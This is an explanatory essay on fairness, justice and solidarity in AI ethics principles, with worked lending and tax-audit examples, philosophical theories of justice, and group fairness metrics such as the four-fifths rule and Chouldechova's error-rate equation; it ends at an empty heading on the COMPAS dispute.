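# Fairness, justice and solidarity as principles for AI, and what adopting them achieves

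## What do AI ethics principles say about fairness, justice and solidarity?

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score, rank and select people, and these systems often treat some groups worse than others. Governments, companies and professional bodies have responded with AI ethics principles, which are general statements of what AI should respect or achieve. Most lists of principles include fairness or justice. Fairness concerns how a particular system or procedure treats people and groups relative to one another. Justice is the wider question of what people are owed, including their share of benefits, burdens and social standing. A few lists add solidarity, which is a readiness to bear burdens for others with whom one recognises a shared bond or situation.

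### How a lending tool can treat groups unequally

Suppose a bank automates its decisions on small loans. It trains a model on its records of past loans to find which features of an applicant were associated with repayment. The model scores each new applicant from 0 to 100, and the bank lends to everyone above a cut-off. The application form does not ask for sex or ethnicity, so the model never receives either. Unequal treatment can still enter in at least four places.

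The fairness of a lending model depends partly on the outcome it learns to predict. The bank wants good borrowers, but its records have no column for that, so somebody has to choose a stand-in, such as whether a borrower missed a payment in the first year. Seasonal workers may miss payments more often than salaried workers and yet repay in full just as often. If one ethnic group does much of the seasonal work, a model that predicts missed payments will give that group lower scores, while a model that predicts final losses will not. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter, describes the same problem in hiring, where a designer has to define a "good employee" and no definition is neutral.

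It also matters who is in the training data. The bank knows whether applicants would repay only if it lent to them. If its loan officers used to turn away most applicants from one group, the records hold few repayment histories for that group, so the model will learn mostly from other borrowers and its predictions for the group will be less reliable. The records also can't reveal which applicants the officers wrongly refused, because those people never had a loan to repay. Past errors then "become engrained into the system", in the words of the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the European Commission.

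Leaving ethnicity off the form does not remove the information either. Where neighbourhoods divide along ethnic lines, a postcode works as a proxy, meaning permitted data that correlates with a protected trait and can stand in for it. Dropping the postcode may help only a little, because other details can together indicate ethnicity too. The bank can also argue that the postcode really does predict repayment. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* quotes the legal scholar Sandra Wachter on how easy that argument is to make, since a science of correlations can make "any data point or attribute appear relevant".

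Even a model with none of these faults needs a cut-off. For example, a bank might score 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 60 people score above 70 and another 20 score between 60 and 70. In group B, 30 people score above 70 and another 40 score between 60 and 70. With a cut-off of 70, the bank approves 60 people from A and 30 from B. With a cut-off of 60, it approves 80 from A and 70 from B. The manager who chooses the cut-off, probably with the bank's losses in mind, therefore also determines the gap in approvals between the two groups.

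Lawyers distinguish direct discrimination from disparate impact, which European lawyers call indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected trait, as a bank would if it required a score of 75 from women and 70 from men. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. The lending tool mostly raises concerns about disparate impact, although a bank that chose postcodes to keep out an ethnic group would still be discriminating directly. The gap between 60 and 30 does not by itself prove disparate impact, because the bank can reply that a lower cut-off would cost too much. The outcome then depends on how good that reason is and whether another cut-off or target would serve the bank nearly as well.

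The two concepts can require different things of a bank. The simplest way to avoid direct discrimination is to ignore group membership, but a bank that doesn't know who belongs to group B cannot discover that it approves half as many of them. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* also warns that group-blind rules can favour the majority over the minorities they aim to protect, because people do not have equal chances to acquire what the rules reward.

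### The wave of documents and what reviewers found in them

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, gathered 200 AI ethics documents from 37 countries and found that 129 dated from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018 alone. They suggest, without testing the idea, that scandals contributed to this surge. In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones, and in 2018 the Cambridge Analytica affair showed political advertisers using personal data without consent. Principles have continued to appear since then. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports more than 800 initiatives in the policy repository of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), though many of those are not lists of principles.

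In the best-known review, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) read 84 AI ethics documents and grouped their contents under eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness, which the reviewers counted as one principle, in 68. Solidarity was the least common, appearing in six.

The count of 68 documents overstates the agreement. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under justice and fairness if it raised any of a long list of ideas, including consistency, diversity, freedom from bias, a right to redress and access to the benefits of AI. A company that promised to check its training data for bias and a union that wanted to share out the gains from automation would both count. Private companies wrote much more about fairness and bias than about discrimination, the term with legal consequences. Ryan and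 Stahl, in *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* (2021), reviewed 82 of the same documents and nine others to try to extract usable instructions. They ended up with sixteen headings under justice and fairness, some of which can lead to different decisions. A bank that cares most about consistency will hold every applicant to the same cut-off, while one that cares most about equity might lower the cut-off or help applicants whom past refusals left without a credit history.

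The six documents that mentioned solidarity mostly linked it to jobs. They called for a strong social safety net, wider sharing of AI's benefits so that society would hold together, and respect for vulnerable people. Only the EGE's warning about data on individuals comes close to addressing how a bank or an insurer should score people.

The figure of six comes from a 2019 review of 84 documents. The United States and the United Kingdom supplied 34 of them, and no African or South American country had issued one. In a later review of 200 documents, Corrêa and colleagues included solidarity in their initial list of principles but not in their final seventeen. They kept a principle only if it had more than ten mentions and a meaning that no other category could absorb, so solidarity failed at least one of those tests. For *Mapping AI Ethics* (2024), Gornet, Delarue and colleagues searched 436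 documents by computer. They found "fair" or "fairness" in 72% of the documents, while 32 documents matched the solidarity keywords from the 2019 review.

Those 32 documents make up 7% of the collection, the same share as in 2019, but that isn't enough to conclude that nothing changed. The two collections have 73 documents in common, and keyword matching is imprecise. When Gornet and colleagues applied the 2019 keywords for justice and fairness, they found only 78 documents, far fewer than contain the word "fair". The later work does support a loose version of the original finding, that fairness appears in nearly all of these documents and solidarity is rare. Exceptions include a 2024 report to the United Nations in which an Independent Expert devoted a section to "responsible artificial intelligence solidarity".

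### What the main documents leave undecided

The EGE put justice, equity and solidarity under a single heading. It wrote that discriminatory biases in data sets should be "prevented or detected, reported and neutralised at the earliest stage possible". For the lending tool, that covers the lopsided loan records and perhaps the proxies. It does not cover the choice of target or the cut-off, because neither is a flaw in a data set, and the group did not explain how to tell whether a bias had gone. The EGE was more specific than most on solidarity, warning that detailed data on individuals would put pressure on "systems of mutual assistance such as in social insurance and healthcare". Presumably, people who learn they are low risks will no longer want to share a pool with those who are high risks. The EGE wrote that "vigilance is required", but did not say who should be vigilant or which data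 insurers should leave unused.

*AI4People* (2018), a European proposal that drew on six earlier sets of principles, found this defence of solidarity in only one of them, the EGE's statement, and attributed this to the group being European. The Asilomar Principles, a list of 23 from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, come closest, with "shared benefit" and "shared prosperity". But benefits are easier to share than burdens. The bank could use its savings from automation to lower interest rates for approved borrowers, claim to have shared the benefit, and do nothing for the people it refused.

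An early draft of the Montreal Declaration, which grew out of a forum at the University of Montreal, held that AI development should "promote justice and seek to eliminate all types of discrimination". The requirement depends on whether "all types" includes disparate impact. If it does, the bank has to account for the gap between 60 and 30, but if the phrase means only direct discrimination, a tool that never receives anyone's ethnicity satisfies the principle.

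Governments have endorsed the OECD's principles, which date from 2019 and which the organisation revised in May 2024. Principle 1.2 covers the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and its title now ends "including fairness and privacy", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The OECD's page on the principle, in wording that goes back to 2019, lists "non-discrimination and equality, diversity, fairness, social justice" and labour rights among the values to respect, but not solidarity. Under the principle, developers and users of AI should adopt safeguards suited to the context and the state of the art, such as allowing a human to decide. The OECD also mentions human rights impact assessments and quality labels. A bank could do all of this with the cut-off at 70 or at 60, because the principle does not specify a criterion of fairness. *Data Governance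 for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that none of the principle documents it covers specifies one.

Writers who do define fairness disagree about what it means. Corrêa and colleagues compare an Internet Society paper, in which fairness means that AI provides "socio-economic opportunities for all", with a set of principles from New Zealand, in which it means that AI systems "do not unjustly harm". Under the first definition, the applicants from group B have a complaint as soon as the bank refuses most of them, but under the second they must first show that being refused a loan harms them and that the harm is unjust.

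Yet a mapping for the Council of Europe found that, of all the principles, justice and fairness vary least from one region to another. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* reports this result and also provides a distinction, from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, that can reconcile it with the disagreement. Hart held that justice has a constant part, "treat like cases alike", and a varying part, the criterion for deciding which cases are alike. AI ethics documents agree on the constant part and mostly leave the criterion out. Leaving it out has some advantages. The OECD's text has to apply to courts, hospitals and banks, no one criterion would suit them all, and governments that would never agree on a criterion can still sign. But the choice then passes to whoever builds the system, who may make it without noticing.

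### What "adopting a principle" can mean

An organisation that has adopted a fairness principle may have done no more than publish it. Of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues studied, 98% were guidelines without legal force, and only 2% contained practical tools for carrying them out. The Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch sorts the entries in its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* by how binding they are. An entry can qualify for the strictest category by providing, for example, an ombudsperson who takes complaints and can question the company's decision. *Politics by Automatic Means?* (2022) found eight agreements in this category, 44 voluntary commitments and 115 recommendations. In AlgorithmWatch's scheme, a recommendation either addresses somebody else or calls for measures that its author has no power to take.

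Publishing principles may not even change what specialists discuss. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2025), a review of 673 studies, found much the same mix of ethical principles in research from before and after the World Health Organization issued its guidance in 2021. This is weak evidence, since the guidance covered principles that were already familiar and the review looked at what researchers wrote about rather than what hospitals did.

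Implementing the principles is a larger commitment. At the bank, someone would have to compare approval rates by group every quarter and send the figures to a person with the authority to change the target or the cut-off, and refused applicants would need a way to challenge the decision. Jobin and colleagues found proposals of this kind in the documents, with data protection offices especially keen on audits, but found little on who should enforce them or which principle should take priority when two conflict. Seven years later, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* reports that there is still no universal standard for building fair AI.

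Outcomes are what happens to the applicants, including who gets a loan, at what interest rate, and whether the debt later ruins them financially. The bank can run its quarterly comparison faithfully for years, report 60 and 30 each time, and change nothing for anyone in group B. Approvals in group B can also rise for reasons unrelated to the bank's fairness pledge. If interest rates fall and the bank lowers its cut-off to 60 to win customers, those approvals will rise from 30 to 70, and people may wrongly credit the pledge for the increase.

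## What does justice require when a system treats groups unequally?

Most AI ethics documents give no criterion for when unequal treatment is unjust, a question political philosophers have long argued over. Researchers in fair machine learning, the field that tries to build fairness into predictive models, borrow freely from these philosophers, but *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) finds that they often misunderstand the theories. The theories also conflict, for example over how a lender should allocate loans when there are too few for every applicant.

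Suppose the lender has money for 100 loans and receives 200 applications, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Applicants in both groups earn the same and are equally careful with money, but 70 people in group A inherited enough savings to keep up repayments if they lose a job, compared with 30 in group B. An applicant with these savings has a 5% chance of defaulting, and an applicant without them has a 15% chance. If everyone received a loan, about 8 people from A and 12 from B would default, and inheritance would explain the whole difference.

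The lender could hand out its 100 loans in several ways.

| Rule | Loans to A | Loans to B | Loans to people without savings | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings first: lend to everyone with savings | 70 | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| Equal shares: 50 loans per group, savings first within each | 50 | 50 | 20 | 7 |
| Lottery among all 200 applicants | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 | 10 |
| No savings first: lend to everyone without savings | 30 | 70 | 100 | 15 |

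A model trained only to avoid losses would come close to savings first.

### Equal treatment regardless of group

Defenders of equal treatment hold that every applicant has a claim to the same standard. A lender needs to predict who will repay, and once it knows whether an applicant has savings, knowing her group does not improve the prediction. On this view, the lender should give priority to applicants with savings and accept the resulting split of 70 to 30. It must not refuse the 30 people in B who have savings just because B as a whole defaults more often.

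The strongest case against equal shares comes from the people refused loans. To reach 50 loans per group, the lender has to refuse 20 people from A who have savings and lend to 20 from B who do not. Each of the 20 refused would have received a loan if she had belonged to B, and she did nothing to cause the gap in wealth. The 30 people in A without savings have a stronger complaint. They inherited as little as the 20 people from B who now get loans, yet the lender refuses all of them, as if they had benefited from wealth that went to other families.

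Refusing a loan can wrong an applicant even if nobody has a right to a loan, because applicants can have a right to be judged by the same standard as others. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017) describes theories on which discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's animosity or disrespect. These theories would excuse a lender that moves 20 loans to B out of concern about inherited disadvantage, since it shows no contempt for A. But they would also excuse a lender that put savings first without ill will, unless it had negligently ignored the effect on B.

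People often say equal treatment means treating applicants as individuals, but taken literally, that would rule out savings first as well. As Binns reports, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that even an apparently individual test is a generalisation. Here, the lender generalises from how people with similar savings have behaved, and it refuses 100 people for lacking savings, 85 of whom would have repaid. So the principle has to require that the lender apply the same generalisations to everyone, rather than that it avoid generalising.

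The main objection is that this common standard rewards inheritance, which no applicant earned. One reply draws on Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, which Westerstrand (2024) summarises in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*. On this theory, people are entitled to what they acquired justly or received through a just transfer, and a bequest is normally a just transfer. But Nozick also required that past injustice be rectified. If the grandparents of group A took land by force, or officials stopped those of group B from buying homes, his theory no longer protects the inherited savings. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen makes a related point about profiling, which Binns quotes: "we cannot simply take statistical facts for granted", because they often depend on how people choose to act. A defender of equal treatment can still say that courts and legislatures, rather than lenders, should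 repair such wrongs, since a loan officer has no evidence about anybody's grandparents.

### Luck egalitarianism

Luck egalitarians deny that inherited savings should count at all. Arneson (1999) describes their aim as removing, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. They distinguish brute luck, which a person neither chose nor could reasonably have foreseen, from option luck, which results from a gamble she chose to take. Having parents with no savings is brute luck, while losing one's savings at a casino is option luck. *What Is the Point of Equality?* (Anderson, 1999), a critique of the theory, attributes to it the moral premises that society should compensate people for undeserved misfortune and that the compensation should come only from other people's undeserved good fortune.

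On this view, the lender may count missed payments that an applicant could have avoided, but not the size of her inheritance. All 200 applicants are equally careful with money, so the lender has no legitimate basis for choosing between them and should hold a lottery. This also resolves the complaint of the people in group A without savings, because they get the same chance as everyone else. About 50 applicants with savings lose loans they would otherwise have received, but a luck egalitarian will say they lose only an undeserved advantage.

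The second premise weakens the case for the lottery. The losses from its five extra defaults fall on the lender's owners or, through higher interest rates, on other borrowers, some of whom inherited nothing. A tax on large inheritances that paid for loan guarantees would fit the theory better. Ronald Dworkin's version of the theory, as Anderson sets it out, supports a similar policy. He held that the state should compensate people for the brute risks they would have insured against if everyone had been equally likely to suffer them, and being born without a financial cushion is plausibly one of those risks.

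Critics of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, concentrated on its racial disparities. Binns argues that a luck egalitarian would also object to its use of family, social circle and neighbourhood as inputs, regardless of how they correlate with race, because people mostly do not choose them.

Anderson objects that luck egalitarians have to make intrusive judgements about how people came to be badly off. For example, a loan applicant may have spent her savings while caring for a sick parent. Since she did, strictly speaking, choose to spend them, a lender following the theory must either hold her responsible and leave her without help, or investigate her life to find an excuse. Anderson adds that the theory insults the people it does help, because they have to base their claim on being inferior to others in talent or fortune.

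Binns cites two luck egalitarians, Jens Thaysen and Andreas Albertsen, who argue that people should bear disadvantages they create, but not those they take on from somebody else. In the carer's case, her parent's illness created the disadvantage, and she only took on part of it. On this view she shouldn't have to bear it, but the lender would still have to intrude on her privacy to find out where the money went, because its records will seldom show this.

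### Rawls and the single lender

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, asked which principles people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or place in society. Someone who did not know whether she would be born into A or B, or have savings, could not design the rules to favour herself. Rawls argued that people in this position would reject a rule that only maximised total advantage, since they might be among those it left worse off. They would choose two principles. The first gives everyone equal basic liberties. The second, in the later wording that Westerstrand quotes, allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. This last condition is the difference principle.

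Fair equality of opportunity requires more than a ban on discrimination, because people with equal talent and ambition should have equal prospects, whatever family they come from. Loans affect those prospects by paying for training and new businesses, though a loan is not itself a position. When a lender gives priority to savings, equally able applicants within both group A and group B have unequal prospects because of their parents.

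Under the difference principle, we compare how the people with the least would fare under each rule over time. The "no savings first" rule gives all 100 loans to people without savings, but 15 defaults a year might bankrupt the lender or push up its interest rates. People without savings might then do better if the lender earned a steady profit on safe loans and used it to back some riskier ones. The principle permits that inequality if it helps them most, so the choice of rule depends on the lender's finances.

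Rawls gives reason to doubt that any of this applies to a lender. He was writing about the "basic structure" of society, meaning its constitution and main economic and social arrangements, because these shape people's prospects from birth. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) warned that his principles "may not work for the rules and practices of private associations". On this reading, they apply to a legislature's decisions about inheritance tax, schools and credit law, and a lender that obeys just laws may put savings first.

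Westerstrand reports that commentators disagree about whether the basic structure includes only institutions that can legally coerce people or any institution with profound effects on people's lives. She holds that the principles bind every organisation that provides or deploys AI, because AI has such effects, can limit people's freedom, and plays a role in keeping background conditions just. Applying them to a lender with 100 loans seems hard to justify, since refused applicants can try elsewhere. It is easier to justify if most lenders buy the same scoring model, because an applicant refused by one is then likely to be refused by them all.

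Rawls mainly described a society in which everyone complies with just rules, and he set aside the question of how to compensate for injustice. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) notes that leading researchers cite him to defend their definitions of fairness, and relays Fazelpour and Lipton's concern that these researchers also adopt his idealised assumptions. If group B inherited less because earlier lenders excluded its members' grandparents, a theory of the perfectly just society gives today's lender limited help. Rawls nonetheless thought that such a theory was the only basis for treating the more urgent problems systematically.

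### Levelling down and priority to the worse off

A lender could also close the gap between the groups without helping anyone, by making only 30 loans to each group, all to people with savings. Forty people in A would lose their loans and nobody in B would gain one. If equality is good in itself, this result is better in at least one respect than the original 70 loans to A and 30 to B. Many philosophers find that absurd because the result is better for no one, an argument known as the levelling-down objection.

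The levelling-down objection is decisive only against strict egalitarians, who value nothing except equality, and very few people hold that view. Most egalitarians are pluralists who also value welfare. They can say that the 30 and 30 split is better in one respect, equality, but much worse overall. Other philosophers think even that concedes too much. On the priority view, which Derek Parfit made prominent, inequality is not bad in itself. A benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, judged by how her own life goes and not by comparison with others. Withholding forty loans benefits nobody, so on this view it is not better in any respect.

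Giving priority to the worse off does not have to mean lending to everyone without savings, because a default hurts the borrower as well as the lender. Suppose a repaid loan gives the borrower 10 units of benefit and a default causes her 30 units of harm. An applicant with savings can expect to gain 8 units, and an applicant without savings 4. A lender that wanted the greatest total benefit would choose applicants with savings. A lender that gave priority to the worse off would choose applicants without savings if it gave each unit of benefit to them more than twice the weight. If a default caused 60 units of harm, lending to people without savings would leave them worse off on average, so a lender concerned for them would have a reason to refuse.

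Critics can object that, with the original figures, each person who loses a loan loses twice as much as her replacement gains. Prioritarians accept this but reply that the loser still has her savings to fall back on. However, their theory does not specify how much weight to give gains for people who are worse off, so a lender can pick a weight of 1.5 to favor applicants with savings or 3 to favor those without. The lender also sees only savings, whereas the theory concerns how well off people are overall, and some applicants with savings may be seriously ill.

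### Levelling down in machine learning

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that common fairness methods routinely level down. Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients, meaning that it catches a smaller share of those who will develop the disease. Its developers can first change some of its least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk", which catches more cancers but produces more unnecessary scans. At some point further changes would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap in recall still remains. The developers can then close it by changing some predictions for white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but the system then misses more cancers among white patients, and no Black patient benefits from this change.

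Enforcing equality can leave the better-off group worse off because developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies a condition of equality. Changing an uncertain prediction reduces accuracy only slightly, and both groups have uncertain cases. The way to equalize the groups with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to raise the figure for one and lower it for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They enforced three measures separately in FairLearn, and each time the gap closed partly because the better-off group's result got worse. One of IBM's methods had the same effect. They also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on computer vision, where most fairness methods lowered average recall for every group.

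Some of the losses in the toolkit results may have been necessary to help the other group. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the uncertainty to the usual way of reporting results, which gives only the gap between groups and not who gained or lost. They propose "minimum rate constraints" instead. Developers set a floor that every group must reach, such as a minimum recall, so making a group worse off does not help them meet it. When the researchers imposed a minimum selection rate on a standard data set, the rate for the disadvantaged group rose until it reached that of the advantaged group, and then both rose together. This lowered accuracy, and the test did not limit how many people the model could select.

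When a lender can make only 100 loans, moving from savings first to equal shares takes 20 loans from A and gives them to B. This is not levelling down, because other people gain the loans that 20 people lose, though critics may still call it unjust to those 20. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow for such cases, citing American colleges that spend far more on prestigious men's sports teams than on women's. Few colleges could afford to raise every team to that level, so equality may require cutting the men's budgets. By contrast, one group does not have to give up better cancer detection for another to have it. A floor of 40 loans per group would move the lender from 70 and 30 to 60 and 40, with six expected defaults. The lender would still have to justify choosing 40 rather than 35 or 50, and it should ask whether it could fund more than 100 loans.

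### Relational equality

In 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld a decision by the city of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools after an order to desegregate them. Black and white residents then had equal access because neither group could use the pools. Besides the loss of swimming, the closure did harm by showing that the city would rather have no pools than let Black residents share them. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare this with Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's marriage law was in dispute. Both governments levelled down, making groups equal by taking a benefit away from those who had it. But Benton County did so in support of same-sex couples, and many gay and lesbian residents saw it as support. A theory of justice that considers only how benefits are distributed would struggle to distinguish the two cases.

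Anderson argues that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a community whose members stand as equals, rather than to make up for bad luck. People are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their conduct by principles the others can accept. They need enough resources and opportunities to take part in politics, work and civil society as equals. Anderson counts businesses as part of civil society because they deal with the general public, so her theory applies to a lender more easily than Rawls's principles do.

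Under her theory, whether the split of 70 to 30 is just depends on what happens to the people the lender refuses, not on a quota. If they can still rent a home, find work and start a business, the split may be acceptable. If they end up at the mercy of a loan shark, or if group B becomes a class of people that respectable firms will not deal with, it is unjust even though nobody intended it. The lender also owes applicants reasons they could accept. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* imagines a credit model that rates people's trustworthiness from their keystrokes as they fill in the form. Such a model might affect every group alike and still treat applicants as less than equals. Even if both groups received equal shares, the lender could wrong successful applicants from B by telling them it had lent to them out of pity.

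Critics can object that "enough" is a low standard, and that inherited advantage could keep compounding above it for generations. Anderson's partial reply is that some goods, most obviously votes, must be strictly equal for people to stand as equals. She also holds that careers must be open to talent, so she objects to a glass ceiling for female executives even though they are not poor. She does not say where credit falls between votes and executive jobs, so a lender would have to judge how far life in its society depends on borrowing.

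### Structural injustice

Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, would accept that the lender did not create the gap in wealth, but would deny that this settles what justice requires of it. She describes structural injustice as the combined result of many people and institutions pursuing their own goals, mostly within accepted rules. Together they put large groups under a threat of domination or deprivation and give others abundant resources. Her example is the clothing industry, in which the American retailer J.C. Penney alone had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. No shopper or manager directs the whole system, and even factory owners can truthfully say that competitors leave them little choice. Group B's position could have arisen in a similar way, with hardly anyone acting maliciously, as parents left money to their children, employers hired through friends,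 and lenders gave priority to savings.

Young distinguishes liability, which assigns blame for past harm, from responsibility based on social connection, which is forward-looking and shared by everyone whose actions contribute to the injustice. They can meet this responsibility only by acting together to change the structure. The lender therefore can't meet its obligation just by choosing a different row of the table. It should work with other lenders, applicants and public bodies on, for example, a shared guarantee fund or a way of scoring people that relies less on inherited wealth. Applicants from B share the responsibility, in part because they know most about how the system affects them. In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown builds on Young to argue that everyone is an agent of justice, and opposes the tendency since Rawls to leave justice to state institutions.

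This is demanding, because the same lender also contributes to unjust structures in housing, energy and much else. Young concedes that nobody can work on all of them. She suggests that those with more power to change a process bear more responsibility for it, but leaves a fuller account for later work. By that measure, a national bank or a credit-scoring company bears much more responsibility than a lender with 100 loans. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that her model plays down the culpability of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush during the Iraq war. Young's answer to this kind of objection is that she meant her model to supplement liability, not replace it. A lender that chose its criteria to keep out group B would still be to blame.

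### Where the views agree and where they cannot

The views agree on some parts of the case. None of them allows the lender to refuse the 30 people in B who have savings because other members of their group default more often. Only strict egalitarianism, which hardly anyone holds, would favour leaving 40 loans unmade to equalise the figures.

None of these theories directly requires equal shares. Luck egalitarians, prioritarians and anyone who applies the difference principle care about people without savings in both groups. Anderson cares about people's standing, and Young about the process that produced the gap. The case for equal shares has to rest on something more specific. The lender might owe group B redress for a past wrong, or be unable to observe savings and have to use group membership as a rough substitute. Binns adds that the right standard may vary with the setting. He suggests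 that airport security should examine every group at the same rate, even where the underlying risks differ, because singling out one group damages social solidarity. For economic goods, he thinks equality of opportunity may be enough.

They still disagree about whether inherited savings may count. Suppose one loan is left, and the last two applicants are a woman from A with savings and a woman from B without. A defender of equal treatment would lend to the first, a luck egalitarian would toss a coin, and a prioritarian might well lend to the second. A better model would not resolve this. It might satisfy the defender of equal treatment by predicting more precisely which woman will default, but the luck egalitarian would still object that the risk comes from inheritance. With more money, the lender could approve both women, but someone would have to cover the extra defaults. A luck egalitarian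 would charge people with large inheritances, while Nozick would say that they owe nothing unless their wealth has an unjust history.

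## How is group fairness measured, and why do the measures conflict?

Applying a theory of justice to a working system first requires finding out how the system treats each group. Researchers usually do this by comparing its predictions with what later happened. They have defined many measures, and a system that looks equal on one often looks unequal on another.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a tax office uses a model to flag returns for investigation. It tests the model on 1,000 taxpayers from each of two groups, C and D, and investigates all 2,000 returns, flagged or not, to find out who underpaid. It finds that 500 people in group C and 200 in group D underpaid. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the predicted property, in this case underpayment, so the base rates are 50% for C and 20% for D. Every taxpayer falls into one of four categories.

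| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Underpaid and flagged (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Underpaid but not flagged (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Paid in full but flagged (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Paid in full and not flagged (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |

Most measures of group fairness divide one of these counts, or a sum of them, by another.

| Measure | Calculation | Group C | Group D |
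|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | everyone flagged ÷ whole group | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | correctly flagged ÷ everyone who underpaid | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who paid in full | 20% | 5% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 20% | 20% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ whole group | 10% | 4% |

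Statistical parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group, and here the shares are far from equal. The last three rows divide the number of people wrongly flagged, 100 in C and 40 in D, by different totals. The false discovery rate is the same for both groups, but the false positive rate shows that honest taxpayers in C were four times as likely as those in D to face an investigation.

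Many models produce a score instead of a flag, and the usual test for these models is calibration. A score is calibrated if, among people who receive the same score, the same share of each group has the property. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) use a stricter version in which the score is a probability, so 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 must have the property.

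Calibrated scores can still lead to unequal false discovery rates once there is a cut-off. Suppose everyone the tax office flags scores either 0.6 or 0.9. If half of the flagged people in C score 0.9, but only a quarter of those in D do, the false discovery rate is 25% in C and 32.5% in D. Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. A model that gave everybody in C a score of 0.5 and everybody in D a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated, although it would judge people only by their group.

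### The four-fifths rule

American employment regulators have long used a simpler test, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 40% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), a ratio below four-fifths is generally evidence of "adverse impact", and a ratio above it generally is not. The women's ratio is exactly at the threshold, and with 100 applicants of each sex, hiring one fewer woman would lower it to 0.78. The bank that approved 60 applicants from one group and 30 from the other would fail with a ratio of 0.5, but if it lowered its cut-off to approve 80 and 70, it would pass with 0.875.

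The guidelines treat four-fifths as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of candidates. An employer can justify a test that has adverse impact by showing that it is valid for the job, unless another test would be about as valid and have less adverse impact.

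The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. An employer that accepts 90% of men and 80% of women passes easily, with an acceptance ratio of 0.89, but it rejects women at twice the rate of men.

New York City has since built the impact ratio into its audits of hiring tools, but federal support for the guidelines is weakening. CBS News reported that in June 2026 the Justice Department accused the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), one of the agencies that issued them, of violating civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers to consider race. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive part of the 1978 text. The National Law Review reported that the final rule was projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, and that the EEOC said other agencies could go on applying the guidelines. By October the proposal had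 reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Employers could still calculate the ratio after the rescission.

### How base rates drive the error rates apart

The tax model catches the same share of underpayers in each group and its flags are equally reliable, but its false positive rates differ by a factor of four. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains why with a short equation that holds for any flagging system.

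Call the size of the group N and its base rate p. The group then contains pN people who underpaid, and the model correctly flags TPR × pN of them. By the definition of the false discovery rate, there are FDR ÷ (1 − FDR) wrong flags for every correct one. With a rate of 20%, for example, that means one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who paid in full gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

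FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [FDR/(1−FDR)] × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group C and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group D. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the difference comes entirely from the first, the ratio of underpayers to honest taxpayers, which is 1 to 1 in C and 1 to 4 in D. A fifth of the flags are wrong in each group, but C has more flags and fewer honest taxpayers, so a larger share of its honest taxpayers are wrongly flagged.

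### The COMPAS dispute

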